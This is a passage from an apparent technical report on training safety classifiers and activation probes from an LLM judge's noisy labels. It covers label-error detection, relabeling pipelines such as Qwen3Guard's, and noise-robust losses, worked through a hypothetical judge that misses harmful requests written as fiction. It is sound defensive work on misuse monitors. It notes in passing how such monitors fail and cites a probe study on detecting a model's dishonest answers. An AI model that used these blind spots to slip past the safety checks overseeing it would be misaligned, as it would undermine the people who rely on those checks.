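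The judge's errors did more harm than the random flips when measured by accuracy, and slightly less when measured by F1. Training with random flips even gave higher accuracy than training with the correct labels, so differences of this size could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues report no significant difference in their results section, although their introduction says that errors which depend on the example do significant damage compared with random ones. The comparison is also uneven because the judge, which agreed with the human labels only 74.9% of the time, probably made more errors than the random flips introduced. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhu and others in which BERT, an older language model, coped well with random errors but not with errors that depended on the text.

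In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) had GPT-4 label texts for 14 social-science tasks, three times each. About 85% of the texts got the same label every time, and those labels were considerably more accurate than the rest. Yet dropping the inconsistent texts from the training data lowered the average F1 of a BERT classifier by only 0.004. This result is easy to misread as evidence that judge errors hardly matter.

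GPT-4 is now an old model, and the smaller training set may have offset some of the benefit of cleaner labels. The main limitation is that repeated runs reveal only unstable errors. If a judge wrongly flags the same code review three times, the wrong label stays in the training set. The experiment suggests that unstable errors are fairly harmless, as the theory also predicts, but it does not measure the effect of consistent ones.

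### Copying and correcting the labeler

The same study's main results give better evidence on consistent errors. GPT-4 over-flagged, with a median precision of 51% and a median recall (the share of true cases it caught) of 80%. BERT classifiers trained on its labels learned to over-flag too, with a precision of 50% and a recall of about 75%. Those trained on the same number of human labels had a precision of 71% and a recall of 54%.

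On some tasks, the classifier was less precise than the judge that labeled its training data. GPT-4's precision at finding references to political groups was 30%, and that of the BERT classifier trained on its labels was 21%. On references to race, however, the classifier's precision was 54%, compared with GPT-4's 41%. These results suggest that the task determines whether a classifier trained on GPT-4's labels magnifies its biases, as Pangakis and Wolken warn it would. The small safety classifiers trained on Llama Guard 3's labels, for instance, over-flagged less than Llama Guard 3 did.

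Research on weak-to-strong generalization examines how a student model can outperform the weaker teacher model that labeled its training data. Burns and others started this work in 2023 when they found that a GPT-4-level model trained only on a GPT-2-level model's labels recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two (*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026). Later explanations include the student's greater capacity, stronger penalties on complexity during training, and stopping training before the student learns the teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a related theory, in which the student surpasses its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes.

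The last explanation fits the hypothetical case. A small classifier can't learn which 4,900 everyday requests the judge flagged if nothing distinguishes them from the other 940,100, but it can easily learn that the judge flags code reviews.

Other theories relate the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement, plus a remainder that theory often leaves unexplained. With only two possible labels, simple counting gives an exact version:

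classifier's errors = judge's errors − disagreements the classifier gets right + disagreements the judge gets right

In the five-group example, this is 20,900 − 11,260 + 1,160 = 10,800. A developer can estimate the last two terms by having people review a random sample of disagreements on requests outside the classifier's training data. The developer should sample the two directions of disagreement separately, because letting one more harmful request through usually matters more than removing one false flag.

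The judge's overall accuracy does not determine how good a classifier its labels will produce. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) analyzes which of a labeler's errors pass through to the student, and finds that accounting for this can change which labeler is best. A judge with a 2% false-flag rate spread evenly over all subjects could be a better source of labels than one with a 1% rate whose false flags are all code reviews.

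*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied teachers that rely on a misleading cue, such as recognizing cows by the pasture behind them. In the paper's mathematical model, if exceptions such as cows in a desert are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data it labels, the student always beats the teacher, given enough labels. If the two rates differ, the student's advantage shrinks with the square of the difference, and the student can fail to improve on the teacher even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image datasets supported this.

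Benign security questions could be exceptions of this kind for a judge that associates security vocabulary with attacks. The analogy is loose, since nobody trains a prompted judge on a set of labeled requests in this way. But it suggests being careful with a judge on traffic where such questions are unusually common, such as requests from a security software company.

A misuse classifier is usually much smaller than its judge, so the student is often weaker than the teacher. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which small students of stronger teachers did worse on minority groups. It is harder to say whether a probe is weaker than the judge, because it has few weights of its own but uses the activations of a large model, which may capture the meaning of the request as well as the judge does.

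### What is known about activation probes

There is little direct evidence on probes trained with wrong labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped up to half of the training labels in 113 classification datasets to compare ordinary probes with probes that use a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking activations down into separate features. The sparse autoencoder probes had no advantage at any noise level, but this result doesn't show how many errors an ordinary probe can tolerate.

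One of the datasets, CoLA, happened to provide a more useful case. It labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and when a probe disagreed with a label, the label often looked wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models label 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote as correct. By that standard, about 25% of the original labels were wrong. A probe trained on the original labels corrected some of the mistakes, but on held-out sentences with the new labels, it was only about as accurate overall as the original labels.

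They then tested only the sentences whose original labels were wrong. The ordinary probe did worst on these, and a classifier that used a single autoencoder feature did best. This would be expected if a simpler classifier is less able to learn the labeler's mistakes. However, people who had earlier checked CoLA's labels disagreed with only 13% of them, so some of the supposed errors may be mistakes by the three language models. Grammar is also very different from misuse, and neither experiment used a judge's labels for training, so a developer has to test its own probe.

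### Choosing what to change

A simple test is to train a first classifier on the judge's uncorrected labels and run it on the human-labeled audit sample, which is kept out of training. The developer sets the threshold so that the classifier catches the same share of harmful requests as the judge, then compares their false-flag rates in each slice. If the judge flags 30% of benign requests on sensitive subjects and the classifier flags 10%, the errors were mostly scattered and training has removed them. If the classifier flags 30% or more, it has probably learned the errors. About 200 benign requests in a slice are enough to distinguish 10% from 30%, but not 25% from 30%.

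Moving the threshold is enough if the judge's error rates are similar in every slice, or if the first classifier does well enough in all of them. In either case, the classifier ranks examples well, and better labels would mainly reduce the amount of data needed.

If the error rates differ between slices but the errors within each slice look random, the developer can keep the labels and use a loss that accounts for each slice's rates. For example, with a false-flag rate of 30% and a miss rate of 20%, a request whose true probability of being harmful is p has a 0.30 + 0.50p probability of being labeled "harmful", and such a loss can in principle recover p. The correction becomes risky as the sum of the two rates approaches 1. If the developer underestimates the false-flag rate in this example by five points, benign requests will appear to have a 9% chance of being harmful. If the two rates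 added up to 0.9, the same mistake would raise that to 33%.

The labels themselves need correcting when the judge is usually wrong about a recognizable kind of request, or when its two error rates in a slice add up to nearly 1 or more. For example, the judge flags 90% of the benign code reviews. If it catches 80% of the harmful requests that resemble them, it is slightly more likely to flag a benign request than a harmful one. The developer needs human labels for this slice, or a judge that can distinguish the benign requests from the harmful ones.

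This rule is easier to apply to false flags than to misses. An audit of 1,000 flagged requests would turn up about 377 benign code reviews, which reviewers would easily notice. But an audit of 4,000 unflagged requests would find only two or three of the 640 harmful requests written as fiction. To find a pattern like that, the developer can take 200 requests that people have confirmed as harmful, have them rewritten as fiction, check that they still seek the same help, and run the judge on them. If the judge misses most of them, the training set needs harmful requests written as fiction and labeled by another method.

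## Finding and repairing suspect labels

An audit shows how many of the judge's labels are wrong and in which slices of the data, but it corrects only the few thousand labels that people reviewed. To repair the rest, a developer has to rank a million labels by how likely each is to be wrong, then decide what to do with the most suspect ones.

### Ranking labels by held-out predictions

The simplest way to find suspect labels is to train a classifier on the judge's labels and look for requests where the two disagree. The classifier must not have been trained on the label it is checking, because it may have memorized that label. The developer splits the requests into, say, four parts, trains on three, scores the fourth, and repeats this until every request has a score. Near-copies of a request have to go into the same part. If the classifier is a probe, training it four times takes little compute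 once the activations are stored.

Disagreement then needs a cutoff, and 0.5 is a poor choice when one class is rare and the classifier seldom gives it a high score. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set a separate threshold for each label:

t(harmful) = average score of the requests labeled "harmful"

t(benign) = average of (1 − score) over the requests labeled "benign"

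A label is suspect if the other label's probability reaches its threshold. If both labels' probabilities reach their thresholds, the assigned label is suspect only if the other label's probability is higher.

Suppose first that the hypothetical judge's errors are uniform, so the classifier scores harmful requests at 0.80 and benign ones at 0.02. The threshold for "harmful" is then 0.15, because most requests labeled "harmful" are benign and their low scores reduce the average. The threshold for "benign" is 0.979.

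| Requests | Judge label | Probability of "harmful" | Probability of "benign" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 harmful | Harmful | 0.80 | 0.20 | Keep |
| 19,900 benign | Harmful | 0.02 | 0.98 | Suspect |
| 1,000 harmful | Benign | 0.80 | 0.20 | Suspect |
| 975,100 benign | Benign | 0.02 | 0.98 | Keep |

The method finds all 20,900 wrong labels and marks none of the correct ones as suspect. Northcutt and colleagues proved that it does so whenever the noise is class-conditional, the scores equal the true label probabilities, and each label is more likely for its own class than for any other. Imperfect scores also work if they stay on the correct side of the thresholds. Scores for harmful requests can be quite inaccurate, since a missed request would be suspect even at a score of 0.3, but scores for benign requests have very little margin because 0.98 is only just above the threshold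 of 0.979.

The developer ranks the suspect labels by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the probability of the other label. The most negative margins come first, so the false flags, at −0.96, rank ahead of the misses, at −0.60.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many such scores on images and tabular data and found that none was best in every case. The most reliable score, which needs only one training run, averages a model's predicted probabilities over every pass through the training data, then compares the given label's average with the highest average among the other labels. Using held-out predictions improved confident learning but not most of the other methods.

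A high rank is a reason to check a label, but the label may still be correct. When *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) applied confident learning to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the suspected errors did not match the errors that people recognized.

### When the classifier has memorized its errors

A large classifier trained for long enough will fit its wrong labels and predict them confidently, so its scores can no longer be used to find them. This is a problem for a developer who takes over a finished classifier and cannot easily retrain it. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the gradient, the list of changes to the model's weights that would reduce the loss on one example.

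Their method takes the gradient g for an example under its given label, using the weights of four late layers. It drops the signs and divides by the total, which leaves the share of the change that falls on each weight:

q = |g| / Σ|g|

Next it averages q over all examples with the same label, and measures how much closer each example's q is to the average for its own label than to the average for any other. It then relabels the example as the closest other class and repeats the measurement. If the example fits better with the new label, the original label is suspect. This works because fitting a wrong label shrinks the gradient but largely preserves its pattern. For example, a photograph of a cat labeled "dog" still activates the parts of the network that respond to cats.

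Li and colleagues tested this on photographs labeled by people. About 40% of the labels were wrong, and the models had already memorized at least 99% of the errors. The method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss and for scores based on the gradient's size. For one model, the audit found 72% of the wrong labels, and 97% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Retraining without the flagged examples raised that model's accuracy from 72% to 89%.

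The results on text were much weaker. The average AUC was 0.72 over nine combinations of language model and dataset. That beat the other scores that use only the finished model (0.53 to 0.58), but not a method that also uses copies saved during training (0.76). In most of the text settings, the audit flagged only 1% to 12% of the labels, although nearly 40% were wrong. Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether retraining on cleaned text helps.

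Confident learning did about as well as the gradient method on images. Over 11 settings, its average AUC was 0.97, against 0.96, and retraining without the examples it flagged gave the same accuracy. Its flags were less precise, at 85% against 94%, and it needed four extra training runs.

The gradient method is of little use for a linear probe. The gradient of a probe's loss is (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢ, where hᵢ is the vector of activations. The label affects only the factor (pᵢ − yᵢ), which cancels when the method drops the signs and divides by the total. The method then only compares the request's activations with the average for each label, which is cruder than using the probe itself. A small probe trained on a million requests also can't memorize many scattered errors, so held-out predictions are the natural choice.

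### When the wrong label is the usual one

All these methods look for labels that differ from those of most similar examples. They find isolated errors, but when a judge wrongly flags most requests of one kind, the correct labels are the ones that differ.

In the five-group version of the invented case, the judge flags 90% of benign code reviews and misses 80% of harmful fiction. The thresholds become 0.53 for "harmful" and 0.988 for "benign".

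| Requests | Held-out score | Wrong labels | Found with a 0.5 cutoff | Found by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, everyday subjects | 0.005 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Benign, other sensitive subjects | 0.15 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Benign, code reviews | 0.90 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, written as fiction | 0.20 | 640 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, other | 0.91 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Total | | 20,900 | 11,260 | 5,260 |

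Neither method finds any wrong labels among the code reviews or the fiction. Both flag the 1,000 code reviews that the judge correctly passed, and the 0.5 cutoff also flags the 160 fictional requests that the judge correctly caught. Confident learning does worse than the cutoff here because the other sensitive requests' scores reach neither threshold, so it leaves them undecided.

Confident learning also estimates how many labels are wrong by assuming that the undecided requests resemble the decided ones. It would estimate the precision of the "harmful" labels at 72%, but their true precision is 16.7%. A developer who relied on that estimate instead of a human audit would conclude that the labels needed little work.

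Li and colleagues' image experiments include a milder version of this problem. On human labels for 100 kinds of object, the gradient method found 54% of the errors that confused very different objects, but only 28% of those that confused similar ones, such as two kinds of tree. In another test, they changed 40% of each class's labels to one similar class. With 10 classes, the AUC was 0.99 for the gradient method and 0.92 for confident learning. With 100 classes, it was 0.94 and 0.69. The gradient method is evidently better at finding concentrated errors, at least in images. But 60% of each class still had the right label in that test, so it isn't evidence that the method would work on code reviews of which 90% are mislabeled.

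To correct errors like these, the developer needs information from a source other than the judge's labels. If the audit shows that the judge wrongly flags code reviews, the developer can add a rule about them to the policy, rerun the judge on the code reviews, and check a few hundred of the new labels against human ones.

### Relabeling with other models

Qwen combined several of these ideas to refine the labels of more than a million training examples for Qwen3Guard. It split the data into halves and trained a strict model and a loose model on each half, varying the proportion of safe to unsafe examples to make them strict or loose. Each model then labeled the half it had not seen. Where the strict and loose predictions conflicted, Qwen labeled the example "controversial". It then split the data again and used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a teacher to correct the remaining labels.

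Qwen's report contradicts itself about how to produce the strict model, which tends to answer "unsafe". In its preliminary experiments, doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, yet the report says the strict model was given extra safe examples. The preliminary result is expected, since a model trained on a smaller share of unsafe examples will predict "unsafe" less often. The descriptions of the strict and permissive models were probably swapped, so a developer who copies the method should give the strict model extra unsafe examples.

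In the invented case, suppose the strict model gives harmful examples six times their normal weight and the loose model gives them a sixth, which multiplies the odds of harm by six in the strict model and divides them by six in the loose one. Both models pass the everyday requests, which corrects 4,900 false flags, and both flag the plainly harmful ones, which corrects 360 misses. They disagree on the other sensitive requests and on the fiction, so those 40,800 requests are labeled controversial. This improves the labels on the harmful fiction, most of which the judge had labeled benign. But even the loose model gives code reviews a score of 0.60, so all 10,000 are labeled harmful.

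The Qwen team says the teacher reduced annotation errors but reports only benchmark scores, with no error rate before or after. The average F1 on requests rose by 0.47 points when controversial items counted as unsafe and by 1.10 when they counted as safe, and the gains on responses were similar. These improvements are small, and better labels may not be the only cause. The teacher also came from the same family as the models that wrote the original labels, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

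*DT-Guard* added human experts to check label changes proposed by a model. If GLM-5.1 disagreed with an existing label, it judged the example three more times. A split vote changed the label to "borderline", and a unanimous vote for a new label sent the example to an expert. *DT-Guard* kept the new label if the expert confirmed it and removed the example if not. This stage retained 1,121,574 of 1,918,565 examples, or 58%.

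Expert confirmation protects against a model that confidently makes labels worse. The paper does not report how often the experts agreed or how many of the 797,000 missing examples they rejected, and it does not compare training with and without this step. No expert saw the labels on which GLM-5.1 and the original dataset agreed, so any errors they shared remained. Removing the rejected examples is also questionable. If an expert rejects a correction, the old label was probably right, and an example that confuses a strong model is more useful for training than most.

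A safeguard that takes less work is to allow label changes in only one direction. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise labels from public and private safety datasets. For images, they let it change "passed" to "failed" but kept every original "failed" label, to avoid losing unsafe images. Gemini proposed 1,353 changes from "passed" to "failed" and 2,104 in the other direction, which they rejected.

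Avinash and colleagues set no such limit for text, where 9,738 labels changed from "failed" to "passed" and only 341 changed the other way. They attribute the imbalance to original labels based on keywords. This is plausible, but they checked the changes only by reading samples and report no error rate. Their 48,218 relabeled texts also include the test set, so a good test score partly measures agreement with Gemini.

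A rule that protects every "harmful" label would suit the hypothetical judge poorly, because its main error is false flags. The opposite rule could remove thousands of false flags, but each mistaken change would mislabel one of the few harmful examples as harmless.

### Correct, drop, soften or review

The developer can switch a suspect label, drop the example, replace the label with a probability, or ask a person to label it. The table shows the results of applying three of these options to the 12,420 suspect examples found with the 0.5 cutoff in the five-group case, assuming that people label them correctly.

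| Treatment | "Harmful" labels afterwards | Precision | Harmful fiction labeled "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 23,900 | 16.7% | 160 of 800 |
| Switch every suspect label | 14,200 | 29.6% | 0 of 800 |
| Drop every suspect | 12,840 | 29.9% | 0 of 640 |
| Have people label every suspect | 13,360 | 32.6% | 160 of 800 |

Dropping the suspects nearly doubles precision, but it also removes every correctly labeled example of harmful fiction and leaves 640 fictional requests labeled benign. Before the cleaning, the classifier scored such requests at 0.20, so a low enough threshold could have caught them. Afterwards, it scores them close to zero. Northcutt and colleagues increase the weight of the remaining examples in a class to make up for those removed, but here that would only give more weight to the other kinds of harm and to the code reviews.

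This loss is easy to overlook. The 0.5 cutoff flags 11,060 "harmful" labels as suspect, of which only 160 are correct. If the developer checked a random sample of 200 before dropping them, it would find about three fictional requests on average, and about one such sample in 20 would contain none. It is safer to drop suspect "harmful" labels only on subjects where people have reviewed enough of them to know that almost none are correct, such as recipes and homework.

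Softening keeps the example but expresses doubt about its label. The cross-entropy loss accepts any value of yᵢ between 0 and 1, so the developer can blend the judge's label with the held-out score:

new label = αyᵢ + (1 − α)pᵢ

Blending the judge's labels with the classifier's scores corrects less than it seems to. If the judge labeled 90% of the code reviews harmful, the classifier scores all of them at 0.90, and the blended labels still average 0.90. A classifier trained on them learns the same score as before.

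Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, use better predictions to correct the labels. They estimate how often each class receives each wrong label, train a model that accounts for those rates, and mix its predictions into the labels only after its loss has settled. They repeat this cycle until the labels stop changing. On image and text datasets labeled with automated tools, the method removed about a quarter of the label errors on average. Nguyen and colleagues warn that in simpler versions, a model can learn from its own wrong corrections and become more confident in them. Their estimated rates depend only on the true class, so the method has no special protection against a judge that mislabels examples about one subject.

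A soft label is more useful when it comes from human review. In the invented case, the strict and lenient prompts disagreed on 10,450 requests, of which 500 were harmful. If an audit of that group finds about 5% of the requests harmful, the developer can label each one 0.05 instead of calling them all harmful or all benign. That label would still be wrong for any recognizable part of the group that is mostly harmful, because every request gets the same value.

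Human review costs the most per label, so it helps to rank labels by how likely they are to be wrong and review the most suspect first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used a language model to direct a human annotator to likely errors in two datasets that translate English into formal logic, where about 42% of the annotations were wrong. The annotator reached 90% accuracy after reviewing 20% of one dataset and 5% of the other. Misuse labels may need more review because disputes about harm are harder to settle than errors in logic.

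At a minute per request, one person would need about 207 hours to review the 12,420 suspects. Reviewing all 23,900 requests labeled "harmful" would take about 400 hours and would also correct the labels on the 9,000 code reviews that the ranking left out. With so few "harmful" labels, a developer who has the time should probably review all of them and use the ranking only to search for harmful requests labeled "benign".

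### Training on a few verified positives

If people can confirm only a few harmful requests, the developer can discard the judge's other "harmful" labels and train on the confirmed ones alongside many benign requests. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested this on spam emails and on dishonest answers by a language model. With 1 to 10 positive examples, the probes did better with many negatives (1,750 emails or 340 answers) than with equal numbers of each class. AUC rose by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was zero for spam and 0.007 for dishonesty.

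Doubling the number of positives with examples written by a language model also improved performance, about as much as doubling it with real ones. But performance fell when the synthetic examples outnumbered the real ones by 10 or 20 to one.

Misuse detection is probably harder than these tasks. The researchers kept only examples that the underlying model already understood correctly, tested on equal numbers of each class, and averaged the gains over the five best probes. On a different kind of spam, text messages, the extra negatives raised AUC by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-flag rate by 3 points. The approach therefore seems most useful for a new kind of misuse with only a handful of known cases. A developer with hundreds of verified requests can expect little from extra negatives alone.

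The negatives also contain errors. Suppose the developer trains on 150 verified harmful requests and 100,000 that the judge labeled benign. About 102 of those 100,000 are actually harmful, and about 66 of the 102 are fiction. If the verified requests came from the ones the judge flagged, only about six of the 150 are fiction. With equal weight on every example, the probe would learn that such fiction is usually benign. The study's linear probes instead gave the two classes equal total weight, so each verified request here would count as much as 667 requests labeled benign. The six fictional positives would then outweigh the 66 mislabeled fictional requests by about 60 to one.

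Weighting does not help with the code reviews. They make up 1% of the traffic but only 0.1% of the requests that the judge labeled benign, so the probe would train on few code reviews labeled benign. The developer can add requests that the judge flagged but people found benign, but it has to draw them separately from the audit sample, which it needs for testing.

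## Training with losses that allow for wrong labels

Repairs don't fix every wrong label, so a developer may also want to change the classifier's training loss. The new loss can limit how much any one label affects the classifier, use the judge's measured error rates to cancel its errors on average, or be corrected with a sample of human labels. The calculations below start from the hypothetical judge's original labels to show what each loss can do without any repairs.

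### Limiting the pull of a single label

Let s be the probability that the classifier gives to a request's assigned label. The cross-entropy loss is −log s, which has no upper limit. For a bread recipe mislabeled "harmful", it rises from 4.6 to 9.2 as s falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The mean absolute error, 1 − s, never exceeds 1.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, credit Ghosh and others with a proof that losses like this one tolerate some wrong labels. The proof requires symmetry, meaning that the losses for all possible labels add up to a constant. The mean absolute error is symmetric because the losses for the two labels are 1 − s and s, which add up to 1. Suppose a random share η of the labels is wrong, and L is the loss that a request would have with its correct label. With the wrong label, its loss is 1 −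 L, so its average loss is

(1 − η)L + η(1 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + η

If η is below one half, the classifier that minimizes L also minimizes this average. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its losses for the two possible labels add up to 1.4 at a score of 0.5 and to 4.6 at a score of 0.01.

The proof assumes that both classes have the same error rate, but the hypothetical judge mislabels 20% of harmful requests and 2% of benign ones. With unequal rates, the guarantee holds only if some classifier could reach zero loss on the correct labels, which means separating harmful from benign requests perfectly.

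The mean absolute error is also hard to train with. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, with its original labels. The network's accuracy peaked at 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data with the mean absolute error, but reached 39.9% after only seven passes with cross-entropy. This happens because the two losses have different gradients with respect to the classifier's log-odds. The gradient's size is 1 − s under cross-entropy and s(1 − s) under the mean absolute error, where s is the score the classifier gives to the labeled class. If the classifier wrongly scores a harmful request at 0.01, the gradient's size is 0.99 under cross-entropy but 0.0099 under the mean absolute error, so with the mean absolute error the classifier learns little from the examples it most needs to learn from.

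Generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed, is a compromise between the two:

loss = (1 − s^q)/q

The constant q lies between 0 and 1. The loss approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0, and equals the mean absolute error when q is 1. The pull is s^q(1 − s), which at q = 0.7 is about 0.04 for the request scored at 0.01. A mistaken label on a recipe therefore affects the classifier much less than it would under cross-entropy, but so does a correct label on an unfamiliar kind of attack.

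### Why these losses can ignore rare harm

When a classifier cannot tell the requests in a group apart, training with cross-entropy leads it to give them all a score of u, the share of the group that the judge labeled "harmful". Training with mean absolute error leads to a score of 1 if u is above one half and 0 if it is below. With generalized cross-entropy, the odds of the score are u/(1 − u) raised to the power 1/(1 − q), which keeps groups in the same order but pushes their scores toward 0 or 1. The table shows the results for the five-group version of the invented case.

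| Requests | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, everyday subjects | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Benign, other sensitive subjects | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Benign, code reviews | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Harmful, written as fiction | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Harmful, other | 0.91 | 1.000 | 1 |

Neither alternative corrects the errors on code reviews or fiction. Training with mean absolute error makes harmful fiction harder to catch, because the classifier gives it the same score as a question about bread, and no threshold can separate the two.

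Rare classes are at particular risk because few signs of harm are strong enough to outweigh the low base rate. If one request in 200 is harmful, a feature that raises the odds of harm fifty-fold still leaves a request only about 20% likely to be harmful. A classifier that minimizes mean absolute error gives that request a score of 0.

The problem begins early in training. If the classifier starts by scoring every request at 0.024, the share of "harmful" labels, the two classes produce total gradients of equal size under cross-entropy. Under the mean absolute error, the total gradient from the "benign" labels is 41 times as large as that from the "harmful" ones, and under generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7, it is 13 times as large. The scores therefore fall toward zero, where the "harmful" labels have almost no effect on training. Giving the two classes equal total weight prevents this,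 but the mean absolute error then leads to a score of 1 for any group of requests with more than 2.4% "harmful" labels, including all 40,000 benign requests on other sensitive subjects.

Zhang and Sabuncu also tested a truncated loss, which is constant when s is below a cutoff, so that the example stops affecting training. They used a cutoff of 0.5, which, when there are only two labels, drops every label the classifier disagrees with. In the invented case, it would discard the 160 correct labels on harmful fiction, as dropping suspect labels would.

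### Tests on labels written by language models

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) compared several of these losses on labels from gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B. The task was to find names in text and classify them, for example as people, diseases or companies, so the results apply to misuse classifiers only by analogy. The researchers trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on three sets of machine labels for each of four datasets, and tested it on human labels.

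Training with generalized cross-entropy instead of cross-entropy made almost no difference. It changed average F1 by at most 0.4 points on each dataset, sometimes up and sometimes down. By comparison, training on correct labels instead of a language model's labels raised F1 by 9 to 17 points on the same datasets.

Merdjanovska and colleagues did better with losses that ignore a doubtful label only if it could be a particular kind of error. One version ignores some of the words that the language model left unmarked but the classifier labels as names. Another does the same for words that the language model marked as names but the classifier labels differently. The best version for each dataset beat cross-entropy by 0.8 to 2.0 points, but these gains are somewhat inflated because the best version was chosen by its test score. The version for missed names, which the paper recommends as a default,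 changed F1 by −0.2 to +1.1 points.

Using a single confidence cutoff to decide which labels to ignore did worse than cross-entropy on three of the four datasets, including by 5.2 points on one that covers diseases and chemicals. Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest this is because most words are not names, so a shared cutoff ignores many correct labels. Most requests are likewise benign, so a developer who wants to ignore doubtful labels should set separate cutoffs for "harmful" and "benign" labels. An audit can show which kind of error is more common.

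A robust loss can also be applied only to the labels that are less trustworthy. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, had a language model rewrite labels that looked wrong. Because even a strong model gets some of these wrong, they trained on the rewritten labels with a symmetric loss and used ordinary cross-entropy for the labels they trusted.

### Correcting with known error rates

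A developer who has measured the judge's error rates can use them in the loss. If errors are uniform, the hypothetical judge labels a request "harmful" with probability 0.02 + 0.78p, where p is the request's true probability of being harmful. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to build this relationship into training.

Their forward correction applies the judge's errors to the classifier's prediction before comparing it with the label. The classifier outputs p, and the loss is

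−log(0.02 + 0.78p) for a "harmful" label

−log(0.98 − 0.78p) for a "benign" label

With enough data and a flexible enough classifier, the best fit gives certainly harmful requests a p of 1 and certainly benign ones a p of 0, even though the judge labels only 80% of the certainly harmful requests "harmful". The correction also limits the loss when the judge wrongly labels a benign request "harmful". Even if the classifier is sure that a bread recipe is benign, the loss from a "harmful" label is at most −log 0.02, or about 3.9.

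The backward correction changes the loss instead of the prediction. Natarajan and others introduced it for two classes in 2013, and *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) restates their formula. Let H be the ordinary loss if the correct label were "harmful" and B the loss if it were "benign". With false-flag rate f and miss rate m, the corrected losses are

"harmful" label: [(1 − f)H − mB] / (1 − f − m) = 1.256H − 0.256B

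"benign" label: [(1 − m)B − fH] / (1 − f − m) = 1.026B − 0.026H

The judge labels a truly harmful request "harmful" 80% of the time and "benign" 20% of the time, so its average corrected loss is

0.8(1.256H − 0.256B) + 0.2(1.026B − 0.026H) = H

The terms in B cancel, leaving H, the loss that the request would have had with a correct label. For a truly benign request, the terms in H cancel and leave B.

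This works only on average, and the loss on a single request can be negative. If the classifier scores a request at 0.99 and the judge labels it "harmful", the corrected loss is −1.17, and it keeps falling as the score approaches 1. A large classifier that memorizes individual labels can therefore keep lowering its training loss by making its scores more extreme. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) points out that the corrected loss may also no longer be convex, so training could stop at a solution that is not the best one. This does not affect a linear probe with cross-entropy, because B − H then equals the log-odds z, and the corrected loss on a "harmful" label is H − 0.256z, which is still convex.

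In Patrini and colleagues' experiments, the forward correction generally did better than the backward one. It is probably the better choice for a misuse classifier too, because its loss is never negative. But it does not prevent memorization either. Zhang and Sabuncu note that a network that can fit every label separately minimizes the forward loss by predicting all of them, including the wrong ones.

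If one pair of error rates applies to all requests, the correction adds little for a flexible classifier, because only the threshold needs to change. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy, makes the same point. Subtracting 0.02 from the finished scores and dividing by 0.78 would have the same effect as the correction. A linear probe may gain more, because the correction lets it fit labels whose probability levels off at 0.02 and 0.80 instead of 0 and 1.

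### Separate rates for each slice

The correction can change the ranking if the error rates differ between slices. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes a version of the correction in which the error rates depend on the request and the average is still correct.

The hypothetical judge wrongly flags 30% of benign requests on sensitive subjects, and a single correction for all requests turns that rate into a 36% chance of harm. With the slice's own error rates, the classifier instead fits 0.30 + 0.50p to the judge's labels, where p is the probability of harm. A 30% share of "harmful" labels then corresponds to a p of 0, so the benign requests on sensitive subjects return to the bottom of the ranking. The developer needs to know each request's slice only during training, because the finished classifier outputs p directly.

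This works only if the judge's errors within the slice are random. The judge flags 90% of the code reviews, so the formula gives (0.90 − 0.30)/0.50 = 1.2, and the classifier scores them as certainly harmful.

The miss rates limit the method more than the false-flag rates do, because an audit finds too few misses to estimate them precisely. Suppose the judge has a false-flag rate of 30% and a miss rate of 20% on both security and poisons, but the audit estimates the miss rate at 6% for security and 39% for poisons, the two ends of the interval from the earlier audit of 4,000 unflagged requests. In either slice, the judge flags 55% of requests that have an even chance of being harmful. After correction, such a request gets a score of 0.25/0.64 = 0.39 if it is about security and 0.25/0.31 = 0.81 if it is about poisons, so the correction creates a difference between the slices that did not exist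 before.

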